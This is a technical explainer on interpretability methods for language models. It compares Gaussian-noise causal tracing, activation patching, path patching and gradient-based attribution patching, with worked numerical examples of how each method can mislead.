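Noise did worse on a task where GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Zhang and Nanda describe the heads that the two corruptions detected as mostly disjoint, which slightly overstates the difference in their data. Measured by KL divergence, token replacement detected four helpful heads, all found in earlier circuit studies. Noise detected three of those four, plus four others that token replacement did not, so its errors were mainly false positives.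 Results were also erratic in a small model that completes Python documentation, although both corruptions ranked the same two heads highly.

The pattern reversed for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, where token replacement concentrated the MLP effects up to four times more sharply than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. Noise therefore does not exaggerate every peak, and Zhang and Nanda say they don't claim that noise-based results are illusory or overly inflated. They raise illusory results only as a conceivable risk. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024), which develops noise-free corruptions for models that combine images and text, cites them for the stronger claim that recent work has shown noise can produce illusory results.

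### Signs that noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that Gaussian noise takes the model off-distribution, because no training text produced the noised embeddings. They report tentative evidence for this from the IOI circuit.

The clearest anomaly is head 0.10, labelled a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. Under noise it appeared harmful on all three metrics, though less so on logit difference, which never happened under token replacement. The head sits in the first layer and reads the noised embedding directly, and it loses most of its attention to the first "John" under noise. Restoring its clean output should therefore help, or at worst do nothing.

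Noise also changed the name movers' attention. On clean prompts, they put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names' roles exchanged, but noise left them with 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the repeated one. This split alone is weak evidence of damage. If the second "John" is unreadable, nothing in the sentence indicates which name to choose, so an undamaged model should also split its attention between them.

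A restoration experiment gives stronger evidence that noise does more than hide which name was repeated. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers, so restoring these heads should return the name movers to normal. Under token replacement, attention returned almost to normal and the logit difference reached 1.04, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Under noise, the same restoration reached only 0.49 and the attention pattern stayed abnormal. If noise had only hidden which name was repeated, the restored heads would have supplied that information.

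The gap is probably wider than the difference between these two numbers. Token replacement reverses the right answer, so full recovery means shifting the model's output from strongly favoring one name to strongly favoring the other. Noise leaves the output closer to an even split, so restoration had perhaps half as far to shift it and still fell short. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also sends corrupted information to the name movers by routes that bypass the S-inhibition heads.

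This result comes from one task in a 12-layer model, and Zhang and Nanda report nothing comparable for factual recall, where noise matters most. It has still influenced practice. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that generate mathematical formulas, cites Zhang and Nanda when it rejects both noise and zeros as off-distribution, and uses averages and related tokens instead.

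### Restoring several layers at once

The height of a causal tracing peak also depends on how many layers the researcher restores together. Meng and colleagues found their strongest MLP effect when they restored a ten-layer window centred on layer 17, covering layers 13 to 22. The score measures the combined effect of restoring those layers, and each layer may have little effect on its own.

Zhang and Nanda compared restoring these windows of MLP layers with restoring each layer by itself and adding up the effects. Under noise, with probability as the metric, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. One likely reason is that restoring a single layer leaves the others corrupted. If only layer 13 is restored, the MLP block in layer 14 still reads a mostly corrupted residual stream and adds a corrupted output, which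 restoring both layers would replace. Several layers may also share a computation that none can complete alone.

Measuring effects in probability also inflates the joint effect of several layers relative to the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the right answer starts at 8.5% and five layers each raise its logit by 0.3 without touching the other logits. One layer alone adds 2.6 percentage points, so the five separate effects sum to about 13. Together the layers add about 21 points, 1.6 times as much, even though they don't interact. This can't fully explain the gap, because Zhang and Nanda typically found one of at least 20% across metrics and corruptions. They recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the individual effects are small.

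Restoring a window of layers can shift a peak as well as raise it. Hase and colleagues point out that a ten-layer window is cut off at the edge of the network. The score for "layer 1" comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, and the score for "layer 5" from restoring layers 1 to 10, which gives layer 5 an advantage over its neighbours. As they shrank the window, the peaks for individual facts moved towards the first and last layers. Many facts in GPT-J peaked at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers 4 to 9 that editing methods target.

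Better corruption may reduce the need to restore windows of several layers. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL with a trained constant in place of the noisy subject embeddings, and measured how much of the lost probability each restoration recovered. For attention at the end of the prompt, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6% with the constant, while the best five-layer window under noise recovered 20.2%. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23, which seem to contribute little, recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The effects of single attention layers also became visible with the constant, as restoring layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovered more than 8%.

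The constant was trained to maximize restoration, so its higher peaks partly reflect that training. The training doesn't explain its lower scores elsewhere, which suggest that noise makes layers that do little appear to have small effects. This seems to reverse the result on factual recall, where noise gave sharper results, but the two comparisons tested noise against different corruptions and on different components. Noise evidently doesn't consistently sharpen or blur the results.

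### Repetitions on newer models

Researchers have kept using causal tracing despite these problems. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents it as a representative way to locate factual associations, and *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) applies the threefold noise rule to Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. *PRISM Edit* (2026) adapts the method by corrupting the subject and the date in a prompt separately to see how each contributes to facts that change over time.

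The original pattern reappears in this newer work. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) traces questions with several correct answers and finds that MLP blocks dominate in early layers at the subject, while attention dominates in the middle layers at the last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. All four have an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in MLP blocks, and a late site where the answer goes, mainly in attention. The early peak is weaker in the masked diffusion models, and the paper's interpretation is that they spread recall over more of the network.

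Repeating the same kind of corruption can't show whether the corruption shaped the result. The masked diffusion study is more informative because it also disables MLP blocks directly, and finds the damage concentrated at the subject's last token in the early-to-middle layers. A gradient-based measure points to the same place. Neither check depends on restoring activations into a noisy run, so they give separate support for the location of the early site, but not for the height of its peak, which varied up to fivefold with the corruption.

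## How activation patching isolates a chosen difference

Activation patching takes its replacement values from a second ordinary prompt that differs from the first in a respect the researcher has chosen, whereas Gaussian noise obscures everything about a word at once. A component gets a nonzero score only if the chosen difference changes its output.

### One pair of prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate activation patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which it should complete with "Paris".

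1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, such as an MLP block's output at the landmark's last token, with the saved value from the same place.
3. Let everything downstream recompute, then see how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

They advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and token, before moving to smaller ones.

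Take the Colosseum prompt as the clean one and write LD for logit(Rome) − logit(Paris). The normalised score is then

score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

When the researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run, a score of 0 means that the patch restored none of the clean run's preference, and 1 means that it restored all of it. If the researcher instead patches corrupted activations into the clean run, 1 means that the patch left the preference intact, and 0 means that it reduced the preference to the corrupted run's level.

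Suppose LD is +4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. If restoring an activation moves LD from −4 to −2, the patch scores 2/8, or 0.25. A patch that only removed the model's preference between the two cities would bring LD to 0 and score 0.5, even though it supplied no information about the Colosseum.

Some prompt pairs avoid this problem. For IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaces the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. The corrupted logit difference is then already near zero, so a patch that only removes the model's preference between the two names barely changes it.

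### Why shared work scores zero

If a component's output is identical on the Louvre and Colosseum prompts, overwriting one output with the other leaves every later activation unchanged, so the patch's measured effect is exactly zero. This holds in both directions and, as Zhang and Nanda note, on every metric. It holds even when the component is essential to the model's answers. For example, a head whose output indicates that the text is English could be necessary for both answers, yet patching it here would have no effect.

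Mean ablation gives no such guarantee. The head's average output over general text will usually differ from its output on the Colosseum prompt, even if the head produces the same output for every landmark.

Some of these zeros follow from the architecture. Each token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens, so all activations at the opening "The" are identical in the two runs. Differences begin at the landmark's name and spread to later tokens.

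Patching is guaranteed to have no effect only when a component's output is identical on both prompts, and some general-purpose components don't meet this condition. An MLP block that turns the landmark's tokens into a usable representation does general work, but it can score high because its output differs between "Colosseum" and "Louvre". Many outputs will also combine information that the prompts share with information that differs. If a head writes both "English" and "Louvre" to the residual stream, patching replaces only "Louvre".

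Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This identifies components that process which leader the sentence names, but not components that would respond identically to both prompts, such as any that represent that the subject is a political leader or that the answer is a country.

### Choosing what to change

The same clean prompt can serve several investigations. For the Colosseum sentence, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest three:

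- Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that handle the landmark and recall facts about it.
- Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language, while the machinery for recalling facts may be the same in both runs.
- Taking "The Colosseum is in the city of" as one prompt, and the same words with "country" in place of "city" as the other, locates the parts that determine which attribute the model retrieves.

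A component could rank first in one of these experiments and have no effect in the other two.

They also list corruptions for the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table shows the three names in order of appearance, so the clean prompt is John, Mary, John.

| Change to the prompt | Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute new names but keep the pattern | John, Alice, John; or Alice, Mary, Alice; or Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
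| Repeat the other name | John, Mary, Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| Exchange the two names throughout | Mary, John, Mary | The identity of the indirect object, but not its position |
| Break the pattern | John, Mary, Alice; or Alice, Mary, John | Features specific to IOI, such as whether a name repeats at all |
| Use three different new names | Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the relevant components |

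The third row follows Heimersheim and Nanda's example. They seem to describe each name as keeping its role, but in the example John becomes the indirect object.

The duplicate token heads show how much the results depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. These heads write the position of the repeated name's first occurrence. In "John, Mary, Mary" that position moves from the first name to the second, so their output changes and patching can detect them. In "Mary, John, Mary" the position stays the same, because the first name is still the one that repeats. Patching a head that wrote only this position would then have no effect, although the model could hardly do the task without that head. The name movers, which copy the name itself, would still score high. Zhang and Nanda explain in a similar way why they detected different heads when they corrupted different names.

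### Two directions of patching

Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary circuit of three components to show why the two tests can give different results. In this circuit, A and B feed C, and only C connects to the output.

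In an AND circuit, C needs both A and B. Restoring A in a corrupted run leaves B corrupted, so C stays off. Restoring B alone fails for the same reason. Only restoring C brings the behaviour back. In a clean run, corrupting any one of the three breaks the behaviour.

In an OR circuit, C needs only one of A and B, so restoring any of the three components in a corrupted run has an effect. In a clean run, corrupting A or B alone has no effect because the other is still intact, so only corrupting C does. The published text uses "denoising" for this last case, but the experiment it describes is noising, which patches corrupted activations into a clean run.

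| Circuit | Clean-into-corrupted patching reveals | Corrupted-into-clean patching reveals |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C | A, B and C |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C | C |

Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where a later component depends on an earlier one, and OR structures where components are redundant, such as backup heads.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this pattern in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and add a third type of circuit, in which the inputs add up. Patching in either direction reveals all the inputs of an additive circuit. They therefore patched GPT-2 small in both directions, and classified connections found only by corrupted-into-clean patching as AND, those found only by clean-into-corrupted patching as OR, and those found by both as additive.

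They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one OR connection did little damage, but the sorting nearly guarantees this, because corrupted-into-clean patching had already failed to select those connections. The AND result is better evidence. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, as expected if losing either one disables the whole gate. Removing two additive connections did much more damage than removing one. The labels still depend on both searches returning about the same number of connections. If one returns many more, some additive connections end up in the wrong group.

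A second example from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how the choices of patching direction and corrupted prompt interact. An imaginary model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompt is two random words.

Patching corrupted activations into a clean run identifies the two word embeddings, the head and the neuron, while patching clean activations into a corrupted run identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the clean computation before it. A set of activations that restores a behaviour may therefore be only a cross-section of the circuit that leaves out essential earlier components.

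If we corrupt only the first word, leaving a random word followed by "Peace", restoring the head's output is enough, because the neuron receives "Nobel" from the head and still has the real "Peace". Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend small differences between prompts when searching for components. Smaller differences make it more sensitive to patch clean activations into the corrupted run, and less sensitive to patch corrupted activations into the clean run. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit is supposed to handle, corrupting all components outside it, and checking that the behaviour persists.

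### The metric as a second filter

A matched pair of prompts rules out components whose output is the same on both, and a well-chosen metric can also rule out some whose output differs. Suppose that on a single IOI prompt, GPT-2 small matches its average figures for the task, giving "Mary" a probability of 49% and odds of 35 to 1 over "John". Suppose also that a head like the one Zhang and Nanda imagine adds one logit to every name. If no other name has noticeable probability, removing this boost lowers the probability of "Mary" to about 26% but leaves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" unchanged.

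With well-matched prompts, such a head may have the same output in both runs and so no effect on any metric. But patching an earlier component can change the head's output, and the resulting drop in probability would count towards the earlier component's score. Logit difference cancels this change too.

Activation patching can't cancel a component's preference for one of the two answers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching*, consider prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A component that always favors the more common word would affect the logit difference without storing anything about animals. They therefore add the same questions with "smaller" in place of "bigger", so that the preference helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half. Swapping the order of the animals does the same for a preference for recent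 words. This works only if the effects keep their signs during averaging, so real effects with opposite signs can also cancel and go unnoticed.

Measuring probability can also hide components that lower the probability of the right answer, such as head 11.10, the negative name mover that Zhang and Nanda missed. Their detection rule required a reduction of 0.027, about nine tenths of the 0.03 that remained in the corrupted run, and head 11.10 removed 0.022. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither negative name mover was detectable, although both were still detectable by logit difference. This problem is specific to patching into a corrupted run. In a clean run, the answer's probability starts near 0.49, so it has plenty of room to rise when a negative head is corrupted.

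The metric can also change where a behaviour seems to take place. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, using factual prompts and token replacement. The summed effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference, the metric Zhang and Nanda prefer.

### Path patching

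Patching a component changes the input to everything downstream of it, so the score doesn't show which connection carried the effect. Suppose component A influences the output and component B reads from A. B may pass A's information on, or A may act on the output directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these arrangements look the same when one patches whole components. Path patching distinguishes them by changing what A sends only along chosen connections.

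Wang and colleagues introduced the technique to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. They ran GPT-2 small on an IOI prompt and replaced one head's output with its output on the same sentence with three random names. The replacement could affect the logits through the residual stream and MLP blocks, but not through other attention heads. Patching this way caused a large drop in logit difference for three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the name movers) and a large increase for two (10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers).

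They then repeated the search one step back, patching only the paths from each head to the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine what the name movers attend to. Patching the paths from four heads, the S-inhibition heads, lowered the logit difference. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" and patched whole heads, they found only one of the three name movers, and concluded that this method alone could not have found the full circuit.

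Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, *f₀* and *f₁*, each of which adds its output to a running sum. Written out in full, the output for an input *x* is

*f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x*

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. Label these copies separately:

*f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄*

To test whether *f₁* uses the output of *f₀*, researchers replace *x₁* with a different input and keep the other three. If the output stays the same, that path doesn't matter for this pair of inputs. Each further layer doubles the number of paths. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers, so it has about 17 million paths, even without counting heads and token positions separately. Researchers therefore use the method to test particular claims.

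Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a simple account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. For example, when "N" appears after an earlier "Nathan", the model predicts "athan". In a small two-layer model, they patched every path into these heads that the account treats as irrelevant. The account scored 28.2% on a scale where 100% means the patching makes no difference and 0% means it is as bad as ignoring the heads entirely, so much of the behaviour evidently depended on paths the account had left out. These tests drew replacements from random web text, so they measured the effect of changing far more than one chosen feature.

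### Gradient approximations for large models

Each component needs its own patched run, which is practical for the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. But Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 connections between components in the same model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

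Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It assumes that the metric *m* responds to a small change and a large one at the same rate, and takes that rate from the gradient on the clean prompt *x*. For a replacement from the corrupted prompt *x′*:

estimated effect = *(a(x′) − a(x)) · ∂m/∂a*

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a component by multiplying the difference between its two activations by the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation. One run on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to compute both for every component. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections between components, using the gradient at the receiving component's input.

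The approximation preserves the filter described earlier, because the first factor is zero when the activations are identical. The second filter depends on the metric, not on the approximation. Li and Subramani, for example, score components by the log-probability of the correct answer, so the effect of a component that raises the probability of every plausible answer doesn't cancel out.

The linear estimate has large errors when the clean run falls on a flat part of the model's response. Suppose an attention weight is given by the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is a score. At a clean score of 5, the weight is 0.993. Patching in a corrupted value lowers the score to −5, and the weight falls by 0.99. The slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so the linear estimate for a change of −10 is a fall of 0.07. A component that controls where a head attends could therefore seem almost irrelevant. Kramár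 and colleagues avoid much of this error by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps that follow.

A second failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output is nearly cancelled by its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the true total is 0.1. If the indirect effect is overestimated by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, ten times too small. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass with a different layer's contribution blocked each time, then averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

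They also recommend retesting the highest-scoring components with real patching. An inflated estimate then leads to only one unnecessary test, but a component whose effect is wrongly estimated as near zero may never be tested. They therefore patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

Hanna and colleagues address flat gradients in another way. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradient over the blends. With *z* and *z′* for the clean and corrupted embeddings and *m* replaced by a loss *L*, the score for a component is

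*(a(x′) − a(x)) ·* average of *∂L/∂a* at *z′ + (k/n)(z − z′)*, for *k* = 1 to *n*

They found that *n* = 5 was enough. Averaging also makes KL divergence usable. Measured from the clean run, KL divergence is at its minimum on the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and ordinary EAP would score every connection zero. The drawback is that the model must process blends of two sentences, which no text would produce.

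"Have Faith in Faithfulness" compares activation patching with two approximations of it, EAP and EAP-IG, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. Each method's circuits consisted of its highest-scoring connections, and everything outside them was patched from the corrupted prompt. On subject–verb agreement, the EAP circuits failed completely until they contained 1,000 connections. Activation patching and EAP-IG avoided this failure, partly because they scored the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP block highly. On IOI, measured by logit difference, the EAP and EAP-IG circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while those from activation patching quickly passed 80%.

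EAP-IG scores correlated with real patching effects at above 0.8 on every task, always more strongly than EAP scores. EAP matched the order of the full list of connections more closely, but EAP-IG did better among roughly the top 50, which are the connections that matter more for building a circuit.

Approximations can give different results from real patching when two inputs are redundant. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) constructs an OR circuit from the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. None of the three search methods it tests recovers both inputs. When *x* and *y* are both 1, the slope is zero, so attribution patching misses both. The slope for each input averages 0.5 along a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). EAP-IG would therefore flag both inputs if the blended prompts moved them evenly along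 that line, although corrupting either one alone does not change the output.

### The cost of a matched pair

All these methods overwrite an activation with one from the same position in another prompt, so the prompts must line up token by token. If the Louvre's name has fewer tokens than the Colosseum's, the saved activation for "is" may overwrite the one at the end of "Colosseum", and every later position will be misaligned too. The Italian version of the prompt is even less likely to align. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that the faster methods, EAP and both forms of EAP-IG, also need an aligned corrupted prompt. Where no suitable replacement exists, Zhang and Nanda accept Gaussian noise as a fallback.

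Researchers must also find prompt pairs that the model can handle. Kramár and colleagues compared the factual prompts "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China", each on two lines. They chose places whose names were single tokens and prompts on which the smallest model they studied did well. Hanna and colleagues kept only 198 examples for a task on word categories because the rest were too hard for GPT-2 small. For a task on comparing years, they replaced a start year such as 1741 with 1701, so that almost any later year in the century correctly completes the corrupted prompt. Each of these choices limits the result to the prompts used.

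A useful control needs more than equal length. Kramár and colleagues also tested their approximation on two unrelated passages, one about worries over a festival and the other about rules and regulations. It worked only somewhat less well than on matched prompts, but the effects it approximated had no single interpretation, because the passages differ in topic, wording and grammar, and a component that handles any of these can score high.

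## Why ablation and noise give high scores to low-level components

Activation patching gives a zero score to any component whose output is the same on two matched prompts. Mean ablation and Gaussian noising don't necessarily do this, so they can give high scores to low-level components, which do general work that many behaviours need, such as turning tokens into usable representations. A short first-order calculation, made for this explanation and not backed by a published proof, shows how this happens. It assumes that the output changes in proportion to a change in one component.

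### Three parts of an activation

A few symbols make Heimersheim and Nanda's contrast between ablation and patching precise. Take a clean prompt *x*, a matched corrupted prompt *x′* and a component's average *μ* over some reference distribution. Then define two more quantities:

- background part: *b = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 − μ*
- task part: *δ = (a(x) − a(x′))/2*

The activations on the two prompts are then exactly

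*a(x) = μ + b + δ* and *a(x′) = μ + b − δ*

The background part is what the two prompts share and the average lacks. If the prompts are IOI prompts and the average is taken over general text, this could include the fact that a name should come next. The task part is what differs between the two prompts, such as which name occurs twice.

| Replacement in the clean run | Change to the activation |
|---|---|
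| Zero | *−(μ + b + δ)* |
| Mean | *−(b + δ)* |
| Activation from the matched prompt | *−2δ* |

To first order, the effect on the output is the change in the component's activation multiplied by the slope of the metric with respect to that activation. A low-level component may have a task part near zero and a large background part, *b*. Its patching score is then close to zero, but its mean-ablation score is the slope times *b*, which can be as large as the score of any component that carries the answer. Zero ablation adds the slope times *μ*, the part of the activation that is the same for every prompt.

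The two scores can also differ in the other direction. If a component's output equals its average on the clean prompt but carries a strong signal on the corrupted prompt, *b* and *δ* cancel. Mean ablation then changes nothing, while patching inserts the whole signal.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for ablations that edit a network's weights. In its model, patching depends on how a component's output differs between two inputs, while ablation depends on the component's full contribution to one of them. Neither quantity bounds the other without further assumptions. In one trained network, patching a single site moved the output by more than the difference between the inputs, yet ablating the same site left most of the relevant answers correct. The paper attributes this to redundancy, since several sites each carried enough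 contrast to change the answer alone.

### What added noise measures

Noise added directly to a component doesn't remove any of the three parts. To find its average effect, write *ε* for noise with variance *s²* in every coordinate and expand the metric around the original activation:

*m(a + ε) ≈ m(a) + ∇m · ε + ½ εᵀHε*

Here *∇m* is the metric's gradient and *H* is the matrix of its second derivatives, both with respect to the activation. The noise is as likely to be positive as negative, so the gradient term averages to zero. The noise in different coordinates is independent, so only the diagonal entries of *H* survive in the last term. Their sum is the trace of *H*, which gives

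expected effect ≈ *(s²/2) · Tr(H)*

*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) states this formula for noise on a network's input. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) derives a version for noise added at every layer during training. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier, the leading term doesn't depend on which answer is correct. It is also never negative, so to leading order noise raises the average loss or leaves it unchanged.

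The formula is easier to read when the model chooses between only two answers. If it gives one of them probability *p*, and *G* is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to the component, Camuto and colleagues' leading term reduces to

expected increase in loss ≈ *(s²/2) · p(1 − p) · |G|²*

Neither *b* nor *δ* appears in the noising score. The activation affects the score only by helping to determine *p* and the slope *G* where the researcher adds the noise. Noise of a fixed size therefore measures how sensitive the output is to a component, so two components with equally steep slopes get the same score, even if one encodes the repeated name and the other encodes that the text is English.

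By contrast, if logit difference responds linearly to a component, its second derivatives are zero. Noise then spreads the results out but has no average effect, because increases and decreases cancel. To get a nonzero score, a researcher has to average the absolute changes, and that score again depends on the slope.

The formula is reliable only for small noise. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) bounds the error of the same approximation for noise on weights. The bound grows with the cube of the noise's size, while the estimate grows only with the square. Camuto and colleagues found that the leading term exceeded the remainder in six-layer networks with 256 neurons per layer, but only before training and during its first 100 steps. Those conditions differ greatly from the usual causal tracing experiment, which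 adds noise of three standard deviations to a trained transformer's embeddings. That experiment also scores components by restoring them, which the formula doesn't cover.

### An invented example with two components

Suppose the logit difference *D* depends on just two numbers:

*D = 4 · g · t*

The first, *g*, measures how well the network has processed the tokens in general. The second, *t*, is the task signal, and its sign determines which name the model gives the higher probability. Because the two are multiplied, the task signal can reach the output only as well as the general processing allows. The values below are made up.

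On the clean prompt, *g* = 1 and *t* = 1, so *D* = 4. On the matched corrupted prompt, the general processing works just as well, but the signal points to the other name, so *g* = 1, *t* = −1 and *D* = −4. Over the reference distribution, *g* averages 0.2 and *t* averages 0.

| Intervention on the clean run | Effect on *D* when applied to *g* | Effect on *D* when applied to *t* |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | falls by 4 | falls by 4 |
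| Mean ablation | falls by 3.2 | falls by 4 |
| Patching from the corrupted prompt | no change | falls by 8 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.1 | typically moves by 0.4 either way | typically moves by 0.4 either way |

Zero ablation does not distinguish *t* from *g*. Mean ablation ranks *t* first, but *g* is close behind with 80% of the clean logit difference. If the network had twenty components like *g* and one like *t*, the top ten would include nine that do the same thing for every sentence. Activation patching attributes the whole gap in logit difference between the two prompts to *t*, so *g* scores zero.

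The three-part decomposition reproduces the first three rows exactly, because *D* is linear in each number when the other is fixed. For *g*, the mean is 0.2, the background part is 0.8 and the task part is 0. For *t*, the mean and background part are 0 and the task part is 1. At the clean point, *D* has a slope of 4 in both *g* and *t*, so the same noise in either one has the same effect on *D*. Switching from logit difference to cross-entropy doesn't separate them either, because noise with standard deviation 0.1 raises the expected loss by about 0.0014 whether it is added to *g* or *t*.

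In causal tracing, suppose noise on the embeddings leaves *g* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.5. *D* then falls by 3.6, from 4 to 0.4.

- Restoring *g* raises *D* to 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2, which recovers 44% of the loss.
- Restoring *t* raises *D* to 4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, which recovers 11%.

With noise, the general component looks four times as important as the task signal. If the matched corrupted prompt were used instead, restoring the general component would recover 0% and restoring the task signal would recover 100%.

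This ranking depends on the invented numbers. If noise had left *g* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.2 instead, *D* would still be 0.4, but restoring *t* would recover 44% and restoring *g* 11%. In this model, restoring the factor that the noise damaged more gives the higher recovery. The example shows that noise can make general processing score higher than the task signal, but experiments are needed to tell whether this happens in a real network.

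The product also explains why logit difference doesn't always filter out general components. Logit difference cancels a boost that both names share, but a component that strengthens or weakens the task signal on its way to the output multiplies the difference, so its effect remains. Low-level components may have both kinds of effect.

### Damage from early layers can spread

Low-level components tend to be in early layers, where a change reaches more of the network. In GPT-2 small, the output of a first-layer head enters 132 later heads and 12 MLP blocks, while the output of a last-layer head enters only one MLP block before the logits.

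Even if many later components use a component's output, disturbing it doesn't guarantee a large effect, because later layers can amplify or damp the disturbance. If each of 11 later layers amplified it by 10%, it would end at 2.9 times its original size, and if each damped it by 10%, it would end at 31%. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) notes that either can happen, depending on the size of the disturbance and on the architecture. In its experiments, performance fell faster when the disturbance was in early layers, but removing up to 40% of the weights in a transformer's positional-encoding layer had little effect on activations anywhere.

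Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, measured how far the effects of a change spread through the layers of four models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They trained adapters, which are small add-on modules, in short runs of neighbouring layers, then compared each modified model with the original on ordinary inputs. Layers before the adapter produced the same outputs as in the original. The disruption began at the adapter and persisted through every later layer. Its total was largest for the earliest adapters, partly because they have more later layers to sum over.

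An adapter also differs from an ablation because it is trained to be useful. Early adapters still did harm, most of all on mathematics problems that the models solved in many written steps, and much less on multiple-choice questions. Labiosa and colleagues take this difference as a sign that damage accumulates over a long answer. Ablation experiments on IOI measure only a single next word, so they may show less of this accumulation.

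Interventions on neurons give similar results. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) disrupts 1% of the neurons in each layer, chosen for the unusual distribution of their activations, and tests the model's grammar. Disrupting these neurons in only the first four layers raised errors by 20% on words such as "ever", which need a negative or similar context, while disrupting them in later layers had much weaker effects. The paper suggests that small early errors compound into broad grammatical failure, as we would expect if many grammatical tasks relied on the early components.

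A substitute value can make this worse if later layers can't process it, the damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. Zeros are an obvious risk, and the documentation for the interpretability library *reward-lens* (2026) describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction. Noise also adds something new to the activations, besides deleting what was there. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, most models could identify a perturbed sentence with 90% accuracy even when it was only three tokens long. Perturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than perturbing all of them, so later layers evidently receive a detectable trace of the intervention.

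Some early disturbances fade. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) rewrites problems without changing their meaning and tracks the difference between the two versions through the network. The difference stayed small when the answer was unchanged and grew when the answer changed. In the model Mistral, it was about 1.7 times as large in the changed-answer group at layer 4 and 9.9 times as large at the last layer. Some increase is unavoidable, because the groups are defined by whether the final answers differ.

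Depth can't explain every high score. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) removes the layers of a 30-layer model one at a time and measures perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly. Removing layer 1 raised perplexity by 2,737% and removing layer 2 raised it by 186%, and the paper labels both as input parsers. But removing layer 0 changed nothing, and layer 11 was among the critical layers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), which studies a transformer for tables of data, one head position has its largest ablation effect at layer 0 and its largest patching effect at layer 6. Another head in layer 0 has equally concentrated attention but almost no ablation effect.

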